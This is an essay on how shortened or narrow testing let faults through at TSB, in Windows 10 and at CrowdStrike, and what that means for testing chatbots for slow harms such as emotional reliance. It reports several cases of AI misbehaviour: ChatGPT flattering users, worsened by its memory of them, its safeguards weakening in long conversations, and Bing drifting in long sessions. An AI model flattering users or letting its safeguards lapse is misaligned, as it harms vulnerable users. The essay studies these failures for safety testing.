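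TSB had planned such a test. On February 28, 2018, its testing forum considered using only one centre but decided to keep both. SABIS then proposed testing only one. Some services, such as cash machines, were already running on the new system, and a full test would have taken the machines offline for three or four hours. TSB agreed, but did not document the decision or report it to more senior managers.

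TSB tested only one of its two data centres, reasoning that if one could carry the expected load, two would manage easily. That would have been true if the centres had been set up identically and had worked properly together, and TSB relied on its suppliers' assurances that this was the case. Testing a single centre also could not show whether customers stayed in the right one.

The immediate reason for cutting the test was therefore a few hours of disruption to cash machines. The schedule contributed indirectly. TSB had promised to obtain a separate environment for running heavy tests without disturbing customers, but it postponed this until after the move because the equipment it intended to use was being used for extra data-transfer rehearsals.

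TSB dropped a separate phase of *regression testing*, which repeats tests the software has already passed in case later changes have broken something, because it lacked time. It had made this phase a guiding principle when it revised its timetable, but then relied on similar checks during other tests. TSB acknowledged that, as a result, more defects might reach customers before anyone found them. The effect of this omission is harder to trace than that of the reduced load test.

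TSB had twice committed to a date before it knew how long testing would take. In September 2017 it dropped its plan to move that November and, nine days later, announced a move in the first quarter of 2018, before it had finished its new plan. An outside consultancy estimated that, at the current pace, the system would not pass all the tests of whether it met the bank's needs until May 2018. Cutting the number of tests to 38,848 would have brought that date forward to the end of February. TSB planned to run slightly more than that and finish nearly all of them by Christmas. The tests ended in April, two months after Sabadell had told investors the date of the move.

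The failure locked two million people out of their accounts, according to Williams (2019). TSB received 225,492 complaints over the next year and paid £32.7 million in redress. The Bank of England reports that normal service did not return until December 2018 and that two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million. More than three years before those fines, Tech Monitor put the cost to the bank at £366 million.

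TSB commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate, then disputed parts of its report. The lawyers counted 4,424 open defects when the system went live. TSB produced a similar total but said only 98 of the defects were relevant to the move. The lawyers also found that when internet banking failed to reach its target in a load test, the bank lowered the target.

In its reply, TSB (2019) pointed to nine successful rehearsals and transition events and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. It blamed the disruption largely on data centres that were set up inconsistently despite having identical specifications. That is a fair account of the technical fault, but it does not answer the criticism of the testing, which TSB acknowledged had missed the fault. A pilot of that size can show that a banking app works, but it provides little evidence that the app can serve millions of customers.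 Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration* reports that IBM, which TSB called in during the crisis, also concluded that performance tests had not provided the required evidence of capacity.

### Windows 10 and the skipped preview

Microsoft released its October 2018 Update for Windows 10 on October 2. It stopped the release within days because the update had deleted some people's files. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) puts the rate at one installation in 10,000.

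The fault came from code that Microsoft wrote to remove empty duplicate folders. Windows lets people move a standard folder, such as Documents, to another drive, and some people who had done this complained about empty duplicates after an earlier update. Combined with another change, the new code deleted the original folder even if it still contained files. Someone who had told Windows to keep new documents on a second drive, but left the old ones in place, could lose all the old ones. The fault did not affect anyone who had never moved a folder, so testers with ordinary settings could have installed the update repeatedly without seeing the problem.

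Microsoft normally gives new versions of Windows to volunteers, called Windows Insiders, in three stages. The last stage, Release Preview, is for people who want a finished version slightly early. The October update skipped that stage, according to Neowin's *Microsoft's silence on the Windows 10 1809 delay is deafening*.

Microsoft skipped the Release Preview stage, but volunteers in the earlier stages had already found the fault. BetaNews' *Windows Insiders reported the Windows 10 file deletion problem to Microsoft* dates their reports to months before the release. Accounts differ on why Microsoft failed to act. According to OSNews' *Microsoft's silence on the Windows 10 1809 delay is deafening*, the reports got too few votes from other volunteers to be noticed. According to Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped*, Microsoft mistook the problem for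 a different bug. Both could be true. A Release Preview stage might have produced enough new complaints to correct the mistake, but more time would not necessarily have helped if staff had continued to misread them.

Microsoft responded by letting volunteers mark how serious a problem was, so that a few reports of lost files could stand out among many minor complaints. It also offered free help with recovering files, without promising success. The company had first released the update to people who chose to look for updates, and it paused the release before automatic installation, which PCWorld reported was due to begin on October 9. At the reported rate, about 100 people would have lost some of their files for every million further installations. Microsoft resumed the release on November 13, six weeks after the first attempt.

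### CrowdStrike and the update that went to everyone

CrowdStrike sells companies a security program that runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company tests new versions of the program at length, and customers can delay installing them. In July 2024 it had a faster release process for small files that describe new kinds of attack. It sent these to all customers at once, because a business without the latest file might be exposed to an attack already under way.

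CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

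According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new type of file could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because their files accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never tried to read it. One of the July files required a particular value there. The program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. An automated checker had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 values.

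CrowdStrike had stress-tested the file type in March and had since released several such files without trouble. It relied on that record and the automated checker, and did not try the July file on working computers before release. The crash came almost immediately, so a trial of a few minutes would very probably have exposed it. The fast release route existed because of time pressure, but such a short trial would barely have slowed the update. Sending the file to a small group first would also have limited the damage, and CrowdStrike later adopted staged release for these files.

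### Why Firefox could speed up

In 2011 Mozilla switched Firefox from occasional large releases to a new version every six weeks. In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (2012), Foutse Khomh and colleagues compared versions from before and after the change, using crash rates, the median time the browser ran before crashing, and the share of bugs that people reported after release.

Users of the faster releases did not encounter significantly more bugs after release, and Mozilla fixed bugs sooner. However, when the browser crashed, it crashed earlier in a session. The results were mixed, but they don't show a general drop in quality.

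In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2013), Mika Mäntylä and colleagues examined what had happened to the testing. They analysed 312,502 mostly manual runs of 1,547 test cases from 2006 to 2012, covering five major releases under the old schedule and nine under the new one. They also discussed their findings with a Mozilla quality engineer.

Mozilla ran its whole set of tests under its old release schedule. After it moved to a faster schedule, testers covered less and concentrated on the features and recent changes with the highest risk, which they investigated more deeply. The faster schedule also made it harder to keep a large community of volunteer testers, so Mozilla hired more contractors.

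This is good evidence that a shorter schedule can be harmless, because it comes from a widely used product. A release every six weeks contains fewer changes than one prepared over a year, so it is easier to guess what might have broken. Developers also have less reason to rush an unfinished feature when the next release is only six weeks away. CMS, by contrast, was launching a whole new system on a single day.

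Mozilla released a new version of Firefox every six weeks but tested each one for longer than that. Each version spent about six weeks in each of two preview stages, so several versions were in testing at the same time. A company can therefore release often and still test each version for months. An AI developer that releases a model every few weeks may or may not be doing this, so its launch dates alone are not enough to determine how long it tested each model.

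The Firefox studies are limited because they cover one browser, and Mozilla changed other things during the same years, including who did the testing. Research on drug-approval deadlines has found more safety problems with drugs approved just before the deadline, so the Firefox result does not hold for every product.

### What applies to AI models

In all four failures, what looked like good evidence came from conditions that differed from real use, and this matters for AI testing.

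| Case | What testers left out | Immediate reason | When the harm became visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov, 2013 | A complete end-to-end test | Parts of the system arrived too late | Within two hours of launch |
| TSB, 2018 | A load test on both data centres; a separate regression phase | Avoiding disruption to cash machines; lack of time | Soon after the new system went live |
| Windows 10, 2018 | The Release Preview stage | Unclear | Within days of release, though testers had reported it months earlier |
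| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A trial of the new file on working computers | Trust in earlier tests and an automated checker | Almost immediately |

TSB tested with one data centre, although customers would use two, and CrowdStrike's earlier tests never required the software to read the 21st value. In both cases, the fault was in the part left untested. AI developers also use substitutes, such as the simulated users in OpenAI's tests of Astra for emotional reliance. Running more simulations will not reveal a harm that develops in a real user's life between conversations.

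The Windows case is also relevant to how AI companies read feedback. When reports are ranked by popularity, a problem that affects one person in 10,000 will rarely rank high, even if it is serious. Ratings from chatbot users have the same weakness, since a few people who are becoming dependent on a model can go unnoticed among thousands who like its answers, and some of those few may also rate it highly. A field for marking severity helps only when the affected person recognises the problem.

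The main difference is how quickly people noticed the faults. A customer who cannot log in to a bank account knows something is wrong and whom to call. Engineers can count failed logins and crashed computers, then check whether a repair has worked. The Windows fault was slightly less obvious because someone might not open an old folder for months, but a missing file is still easy to recognise. Someone who has slowly come to depend on a chatbot may never recognise that it has caused a problem.

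This also limits what AI developers can learn from Firefox. Browser crashes and bug reports show fairly quickly whether a release has gone wrong. Mozilla's engineers also knew which code they had changed and could direct their tests to it. Further training can change a model's behaviour in areas its developers did not mean to touch, so they have less guidance about which tests they can safely leave out. The Firefox record supports short testing for faults that appear quickly and produce a clear signal, such as errors in code a model writes. It provides no evidence about emotional reliance, because neither study measured anything that takes weeks to develop in a person's life.

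## Calculating what a test of a given length can detect

A test that finds no harm cannot rule out harm below a certain rate. That rate depends on how many people took part, how long they used the model and what the testers recorded. A developer can calculate it before testing begins, and a reader of a system card can calculate it afterwards if the card gives these details.

These calculations apply to harms that a person either suffers or does not. A test that scores everyone, for example on a loneliness questionnaire, can detect a small average change with fewer people, but a few serious cases may not show up in the average.

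### When nobody comes to harm

Suppose every user of a model has the same chance, p, of experiencing a certain harm. The chance that one tester doesn't experience it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of N testers experience it is (1 − p)^N. With 100 testers and a true rate of 1%, this is 0.99^100, so about 37% of such tests would find no cases of the harm.

Statisticians usually look for the rate of harm, p, at which N people would have only a 5% chance of all escaping harm. They solve (1 − p)^N = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is very close to 3/N when it is small. By this *rule of three*, if none of N people comes to harm, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3/N.

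*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have seen no complications from an operation. It credits the rule to the statistician Hanley and applies it to groups of more than 30 patients. With ten patients, the rule gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends an exact formula that also works for other levels of confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

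If a test with 100 people finds no cases of a harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. If a test of that size found no cases, the limit would be 0.31%.

That limit is a ceiling and a poor estimate of the actual rate. ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, according to Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, and 0.31% of them is nearly 2.8 million people. A trial of 981 people that found no cases could not rule out that many, but it would give no reason to expect them. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such ceilings in later calculations out of caution may lead to worse decisions. They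 recommend combining the test result with whatever else is known about the risk and keeping the full range of likely rates.

### Forecasting rare answers

The same arithmetic applies to a model's answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a typical evaluation contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while a model in use answers billions a day. A bad answer may therefore first appear after release.

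Jones and colleagues get more information out of each query by estimating its chance of producing a bad answer instead of recording one pass or fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99 times may comply the hundredth time. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest chances of a bad answer. After a mathematical transformation, these highest chances rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest chances in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of queries.

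In one study, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts are rough and can shift with the choice of test queries, but they could warn a developer about a problem that no tester has yet seen.

The method helps when a test has too few queries. It assumes that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as testers sent before it. Like OpenAI's simulated conversations, it evaluates only the model's side of the exchange.

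### Adding the delay

To allow for slow harms, let p be the share of users who would eventually come to harm if they kept using the model. Let F(T) be the share of those harms that have become visible by day T. The chance that any one tester shows the harm during the test is then p multiplied by F(T), and the chance of seeing at least one case is:

1 − (1 − pF(T))^N

As an illustration, let p be 0.07%, or seven users in 10,000. This is OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is not a measure of harm caused by ChatGPT. Assume that the harm takes 60 days to appear on average, with an exponential distribution, so that F(T) = 1 − e^(−T/60). An affected user who has not yet shown the harm then has the same chance of showing it each day.

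| Length of test | Share of harms visible by the end | People needed for a 95% chance of one case | Chance of one case among 981 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 38,900 | 7% |
| 28 days | 37% | 11,500 | 23% |
| 180 days | 95% | 4,500 | 48% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 4,300 | 50% |

Even with unlimited time, 981 people would be too few to detect this harm reliably. Cutting the test to a week makes the shortage about nine times worse.

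Delay also makes a clean result less reassuring, because the ceiling on eventual harm rises from 3/N to 3/N divided by F(T). If harms take 60 days on average to appear, the ceiling rises from 0.31% to 0.82% for 981 people over 28 days, and from 3% to about 27% for 100 people over seven days. The second test could therefore find no harm even if the model would eventually harm a quarter of its users.

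### Separating the model's effect from background cases

A single case of psychosis or suicidality does not show that the model caused it. Some people become psychotic or suicidal whether or not they use a chatbot, so a large enough test will include some of them.

Drug researchers have the same problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none of them had liver trouble, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in such a group even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size that did not receive it.

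When a harm is normally very rare, a test that finds no cases can still leave a large increase possible. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of a drug tested on 6,000 people for six months, or 3,000 person-years. If nobody's liver fails, the upper limit on the rate of liver failure is one case per 1,000 person-years. If the normal rate is one per 100,000, the study has ruled out only an increase of more than a hundredfold.

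A developer can deal with background cases by comparing users of the new model with users of the old one. Suppose 0.07% of people on the old version show the harm and the new version doubles this to 0.14%. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The answer is about 34,000 people per group, with roughly 24 cases expected on the old version and 48 on the new one. A test with much smaller groups could easily miss a doubling by chance.

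Groups of 34,000 people are large enough only if testers wait for every case to appear and recognise each one. If the test ends after 28 days and only 37% of cases in each group have appeared by then, each group needs about 90,000 people.

False alarms can increase the required sample size even more. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the company's automated detection of signs of mental distress with screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector caught every real case but also wrongly flagged 1% of unaffected users, the flagged rates in the two groups would be about 1.07% and 1.14%. Each group would then need about 357,000 people, more than ten times the original number. Having a clinician check the flagged cases would reduce that number but take more time.

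### A huge test that counts the wrong thing

A large developer can find that many people. For example, an A/B test could give a new version of a chatbot to 8 million users for one week. That is 1% of the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had reported for ChatGPT by October 2025, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

With the same illustrative rate and delay, 5,600 of these people would eventually be harmed if they kept using the new version. About 600 would show the harm during the week and the other 5,000 later. Six hundred cases would be plenty to study, but the developer would count none of them if it recorded only ratings and return visits.

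The cases would not show up in user ratings or return visits either. If all 600 people gave the new version a thumbs-down, they would still be fewer than one in 10,000 of its users, and any who came back more often would make it look better. After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail.

The formula can include this by adding s, the share of visible cases that the chosen measure records:

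1 − (1 − p × F(T) × s)^N

If s is zero, the chance of detecting anything is zero, no matter how many people the test includes or how many days it runs. The same is true if F(T) is zero because the test ended before any harm could appear. A test can therefore fail on size, duration or choice of measure even when the other two are excellent. When a medical study reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a claim that an AI model passed its tests.

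### How much depends on the assumptions

The result depends heavily on the assumed delay, and there is little evidence about it. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports of mental-health harm linked to chatbots, which a support group had collected. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months in the 64 reports that gave it, and the median length of symptoms was four months in the 84 reports that gave it.

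These figures suggest that many people had used a chatbot for much longer than 60 days before the trouble began. They do not measure the delay directly, because the two medians come from different sets of reports. The reports are also unverified and come only from people who chose to describe a harm.

The next table shows how many people are needed for a 95% chance of at least one case when the rate stays at 0.07% and only the delay varies.

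| Assumed delay before the harm appears | 28-day test | 7-day test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days on average | 5,700 | 14,500 |
| 60 days on average | 11,500 | 38,900 |
| 240 days on average | 38,900 | 149,000 |
| 60 days on average, with no cases in the first 14 days | 16,300 | No number is enough |

The last row shows when extra testers can replace extra days. If the delay is exponential, a few harms appear on the first day, so a very large group can find them in a week. If dependence on a chatbot takes at least two weeks to form, a one-week test will miss it however many testers it has. For slow-onset harms, a minimum delay seems more realistic than a steady daily risk from the start.

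Risk also varies between users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content in conversations, and that very heavy users showed more signs of dependence. The calculation still holds if testers are a random sample of users, but this variation matters if heavy users are over- or under-represented.

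For example, if all the harm fell on the heaviest 1% of users, their rate of harm would be 7%. A 28-day test of only these users would need about 115 people instead of 11,500, while a test that excluded them would not detect the harm.

In the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues, the average participant used ChatGPT far less than the heaviest user, at 5.32 minutes a day compared with 27.65. The 981 participants exchanged a little over 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

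By contrast, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from just 19 people who reported psychological harm. One person's log contained 121,415 messages over 583 days, or more than 200 a day. The trial provides very little evidence about use on that scale. Paying volunteers to chat for hours might not reproduce it, since heavy use can result from distress as well as cause it.

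The formula also assumes that testers are independent. People recruited from the same school or online community may share problems and habits, so each additional person adds less information. For groups of equal size, statisticians divide the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r measures how alike its members are. *Multi-faceted intervention to improve management of antibiotics for children* describes a trial across medical practices planned using an r of 0.03. At that value, 1,000 testers from ten online communities of 100 people would provide only about as much information as 250 independent testers. The right value for chatbot harms could be quite different.

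Some shared risks come from the product. OpenAI has seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made its flattery worse. The model has little to remember about testers with new accounts, so even a large number of them could miss this problem.

### The periods that drug regulators expect

Drug regulators have had a standard for this kind of testing since the 1990s. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) sets out the guideline, usually known as ICH E1, that Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on. It covers drugs that people take for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. The agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure* page still lists it as the current version.

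Under the guideline, about 1,500 people should take a new drug before approval, including those who take it only briefly. Usually 300 to 600 should take it for six months, which is enough to observe delayed effects that occur in roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients. At least 100 should take it for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the guideline allows the conclusion that the true one-year rate is probably no higher than 3%, which matches the rule of three.

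These periods are far longer than the testing windows that AI developers have disclosed, but the numbers of people are modest. Under ICH E1, trials are not expected to describe effects that occur in fewer than one in 1,000 patients, and the illustrative 0.07% is about one in 1,400. In the 60-day example, 600 people followed for six months would have only a 33% chance of including at least one case. Copying the drug standard would therefore make common slow harms much easier to detect, but tests would still miss most rare ones.

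The guideline's reasoning would not always justify a long test. It notes that most side effects first appear within a few months, and that 100 people for a year was chosen largely for practical reasons. Japan accepted as few as 500 people in total because it required monitoring after a drug went on sale.

However, ICH E1 calls for larger or longer trials when researchers have a specific reason to expect late effects, such as experience with a related drug. It also calls for enough participants to detect an increase when a drug might make a common problem more common. Both exceptions fit emotional reliance and other mental-health harms from chatbots, since earlier models have prompted reports of these harms and many people have such problems without using AI.

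Unlike a drug, a chatbot may also change during a trial. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1, so a six-month trial of the older model that began when the card came out would have had almost four months left.

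## Sorting harms by what it takes to observe them

To calculate what a test could detect, a developer has to know how long a harm takes to appear, how many users are at risk and how to recognise a case. These differ greatly between a weapons recipe and dependence on a chatbot. Asking six questions about each harm before testing starts helps a developer choose a test that could reveal it.

1. How long does the harm take to appear? This sets the minimum number of days.
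2. How long a conversation does it need? Some faults show in one reply and others only after dozens of messages. Dozens of messages may take just an afternoon, so a long conversation does not always require a long test.
3. Does it depend on memory or personal history? If so, testers with new accounts and invented problems may never see it.
4. How small is the vulnerable group? This determines how many people a test needs, and whether the developer should recruit people at particular risk.
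5. Does a valid measure exist? A measure is valid if it tracks the harm itself, which a thumbs-up rating does not.
6. Is the victim the user or a third party? A tester can safely play a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack, because the intended victim is never attacked. A tester cannot pretend to become dependent on a chatbot and learn whether real users would.

### Bing and the length of a conversation

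Microsoft learned that conversation length matters in February 2023, when it opened a preview of a Bing chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The company had looked for risks beforehand, and Sarah Bird, a leader of its responsible AI work, said at the launch that it had developed a new way to identify them with generative tools, according to Tech Wire Asia's *ChatGPT*.

Within a week, users were getting answers Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reports that Bing could become repetitive or depart from its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions, partly because a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering. Digital Trends' *Microsoft responds to ChatGPT Bing’s first week of trial by fire* gives "I want to be human" as an example of what the chatbot wrote in long sessions.

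Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would use a search tool for "social entertainment". According to TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails*, it also had not expected sessions as long as the two-hour conversation in which the chatbot gave disturbing replies to Kevin Roose of the New York Times. The company limited each session to five questions, then raised the limit to six. Fortune (2023) reported that it also experimented with letting users restart a conversation or choose its tone.

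The fault needed a long conversation, but Roose's took only two hours, so a tester could have had a similar one on any working day. The repair, a limit of six questions per conversation, also addressed only conversation length. It prevents failures that emerge around the fifteenth question, but somebody can still have a six-question conversation every night for a year.

Long conversations can also weaken safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's protections were more reliable in short exchanges. The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal thoughts, but many messages later give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. A test of single messages would record only the correct first answer. Because the failure is in the model's text, testers can look for it in long simulated conversations without putting anyone at risk.

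### The OpenAI and MIT studies

Emotional reliance is harder to observe because it develops in a person. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI began studying its chatbot's effects on users after introducing a more natural voice mode in May 2024. It worked with the MIT Media Lab on a four-week trial and on an analysis of how people were already using ChatGPT.

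Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the trial's 981 participants to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Before and after the trial, they measured loneliness, time spent socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

The assigned voice and topic made no significant difference to these outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot for longer did worse, whichever group they were in. Participants as a whole were less lonely at the end of the trial, but they socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so these changes might have come from the time of year or anything else that happened during the month.

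Phang and colleagues studied ordinary use. In November 2024 they received 4,076 survey responses, 2,333 from a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode and 1,743 from "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group called it a friend.

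The survey reached only people who chose to answer a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, while the voice mode had at first been available only on phones. The researchers therefore also ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for signs of problems such as loneliness or dependence. Power users' conversations showed more of these signs, which suggests that power users did differ from other users, even though their survey answers were similar. But a classifier can detect only what appears in a conversation, and someone may never tell ChatGPT that they have stopped seeing friends.

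### One conversation compared with a month

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) comes closest to showing what a one-day test would miss. The researchers, mostly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, altered a Llama model's internal activity to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. The most relationship-seeking version joked and expressed emotion and interest in becoming closer to the user, while the least relationship-seeking version was cold and formal.

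In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to four points. A developer who relied on first impressions would therefore have overestimated how engaging people would find these versions after repeated use.

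Other effects appeared only with repeated use. After a month, people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions were almost six points more interested in having an AI companion in future. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this a month later. Belief that AI systems really are conscious rose by about five points after a month of relationship-seeking AI. After one conversation, it rose by less than one point, which could have been chance.

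Participants' sadness about conversations ending also rose by about two points a week. Most of that increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access, so it may partly be an ordinary reaction to saying goodbye. When the trial ended, 44% of participants said goodbye to the model, and people were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after one conversation. The researchers did not assign people randomly between the two trials, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons within each one.

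After four weeks, people who had used relationship-seeking versions of the model had about the same emotional and social health as people who had used the colder versions. They had become more attached to the model but not measurably worse off, so whether the attachment counts as harm depends on what happens later.

### Trials that found harm, benefit or no effect

A comparison between two chatbots cannot detect an effect that both of them have. To detect such an effect, researchers need a group of people who carry on as before. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, included such a group in a trial of 12,365 French adults. They asked half to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. This half became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the others, and ate more dinners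 alone. They still found the conversations pleasant, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

This is the strongest evidence so far that regular personal conversations with a chatbot can make people lonelier. The trial was large and randomised, and dinners alone are a more concrete measure than a feeling. But the trial doesn't show which part of the daily task caused this. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. If so, writing about one's problems in a diary every day might have a similar effect, but the trial had no diary group.

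A study by Kirk and colleagues fits this explanation. People assigned to talk with AI about emotional subjects for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who talked with it about politics. Since both groups used AI, the difference came from what they discussed.

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) did include a journal group. For two weeks, 296 first-year students texted a supportive chatbot, texted another student or wrote a short journal entry. The chatbot improved students' mood compared with the journal, but only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Chatbot users did not become lonelier over the two weeks than students who kept a journal.

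The style of a chatbot's answers can also affect how satisfied people are with human contact. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either used no AI or discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. After three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they spent no less time with other people.

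A drop of 0.19 points would be hard for anyone to notice in their own life, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. The drop still matters for testing because people preferred the chatbot that caused it. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of the 500 people who tried all three styles chose the sycophantic one.

Some trials have found no overall effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either with the chatbot Replika or on word games. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

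That result should reassure people who fear that any companion chatbot is addictive, but it is weaker evidence that Replika has no effect on loneliness. A simple comparison needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size Ibrahim and colleagues found for social satisfaction. Correcting for people's starting scores lowers that number, but a study of 183 people in total could still easily miss such an effect.

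Other researchers have found benefits. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues had people talk to a friendly, empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes. Their loneliness fell about as much as that of people who talked to another person, and the benefit appeared again when participants talked daily for a week, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes the researchers as claiming the benefit only "at the time scales of a day and a week". Osmonbekov describes a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

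These findings are compatible with the French ones. Chatbots might comfort people at first and isolate some of them later, or they might help older people who live alone and harm people who would otherwise have gone out. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, conversations with relationship-seeking AI improved mood less as the month went on. Nobody has yet followed the same people closely enough to see a benefit turn into harm, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with one-week tests, which might correctly find a benefit but give the wrong impression of the effect after a month.

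### Why heavy users may be worse off anyway

Several of these studies link heavy use to poor outcomes, but the extra hours may not have caused them. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the researchers chose only the voice and the topic, and participants decided how long to talk.

Suppose 100 people join a trial of a chatbot that has no effect on anyone. In the second week, 20 of them go through a breakup. They become lonelier and, wanting company, talk to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day instead of five. At the end, the heavy users are much lonelier than the light users, but the breakups caused both differences. Adjusting for how lonely people were on the first day would not remove the link, because the breakups came later.

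Loneliness can also lead directly to chatbot use. A 12-month study in *Psychological Science*, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. Both processes may be at work, in which case a lonely person could turn to a chatbot and then become lonelier.

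Why people use AI companions matters as well as how much they use them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) studied users of the role-playing service Character.AI and found that more intensive use in general went with higher wellbeing, but use for companionship went with lower wellbeing. People with few friends offline were more likely to use the service for companionship. The association with lower wellbeing could be causal, as the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests, or it could mean that unhappy people look for companions.

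*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that, among older people in Guangzhou, companionship use was associated with less loneliness, while emotional dependence on the AI was associated with more. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the AI use or the loneliness came first.

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. In the French trial, people going through a breakup were about equally likely to be in either group, so breakups cannot explain the difference. But participants talked to an AI because researchers asked them to. Someone who turns to a chatbot on their own late at night may respond differently, for better or worse.

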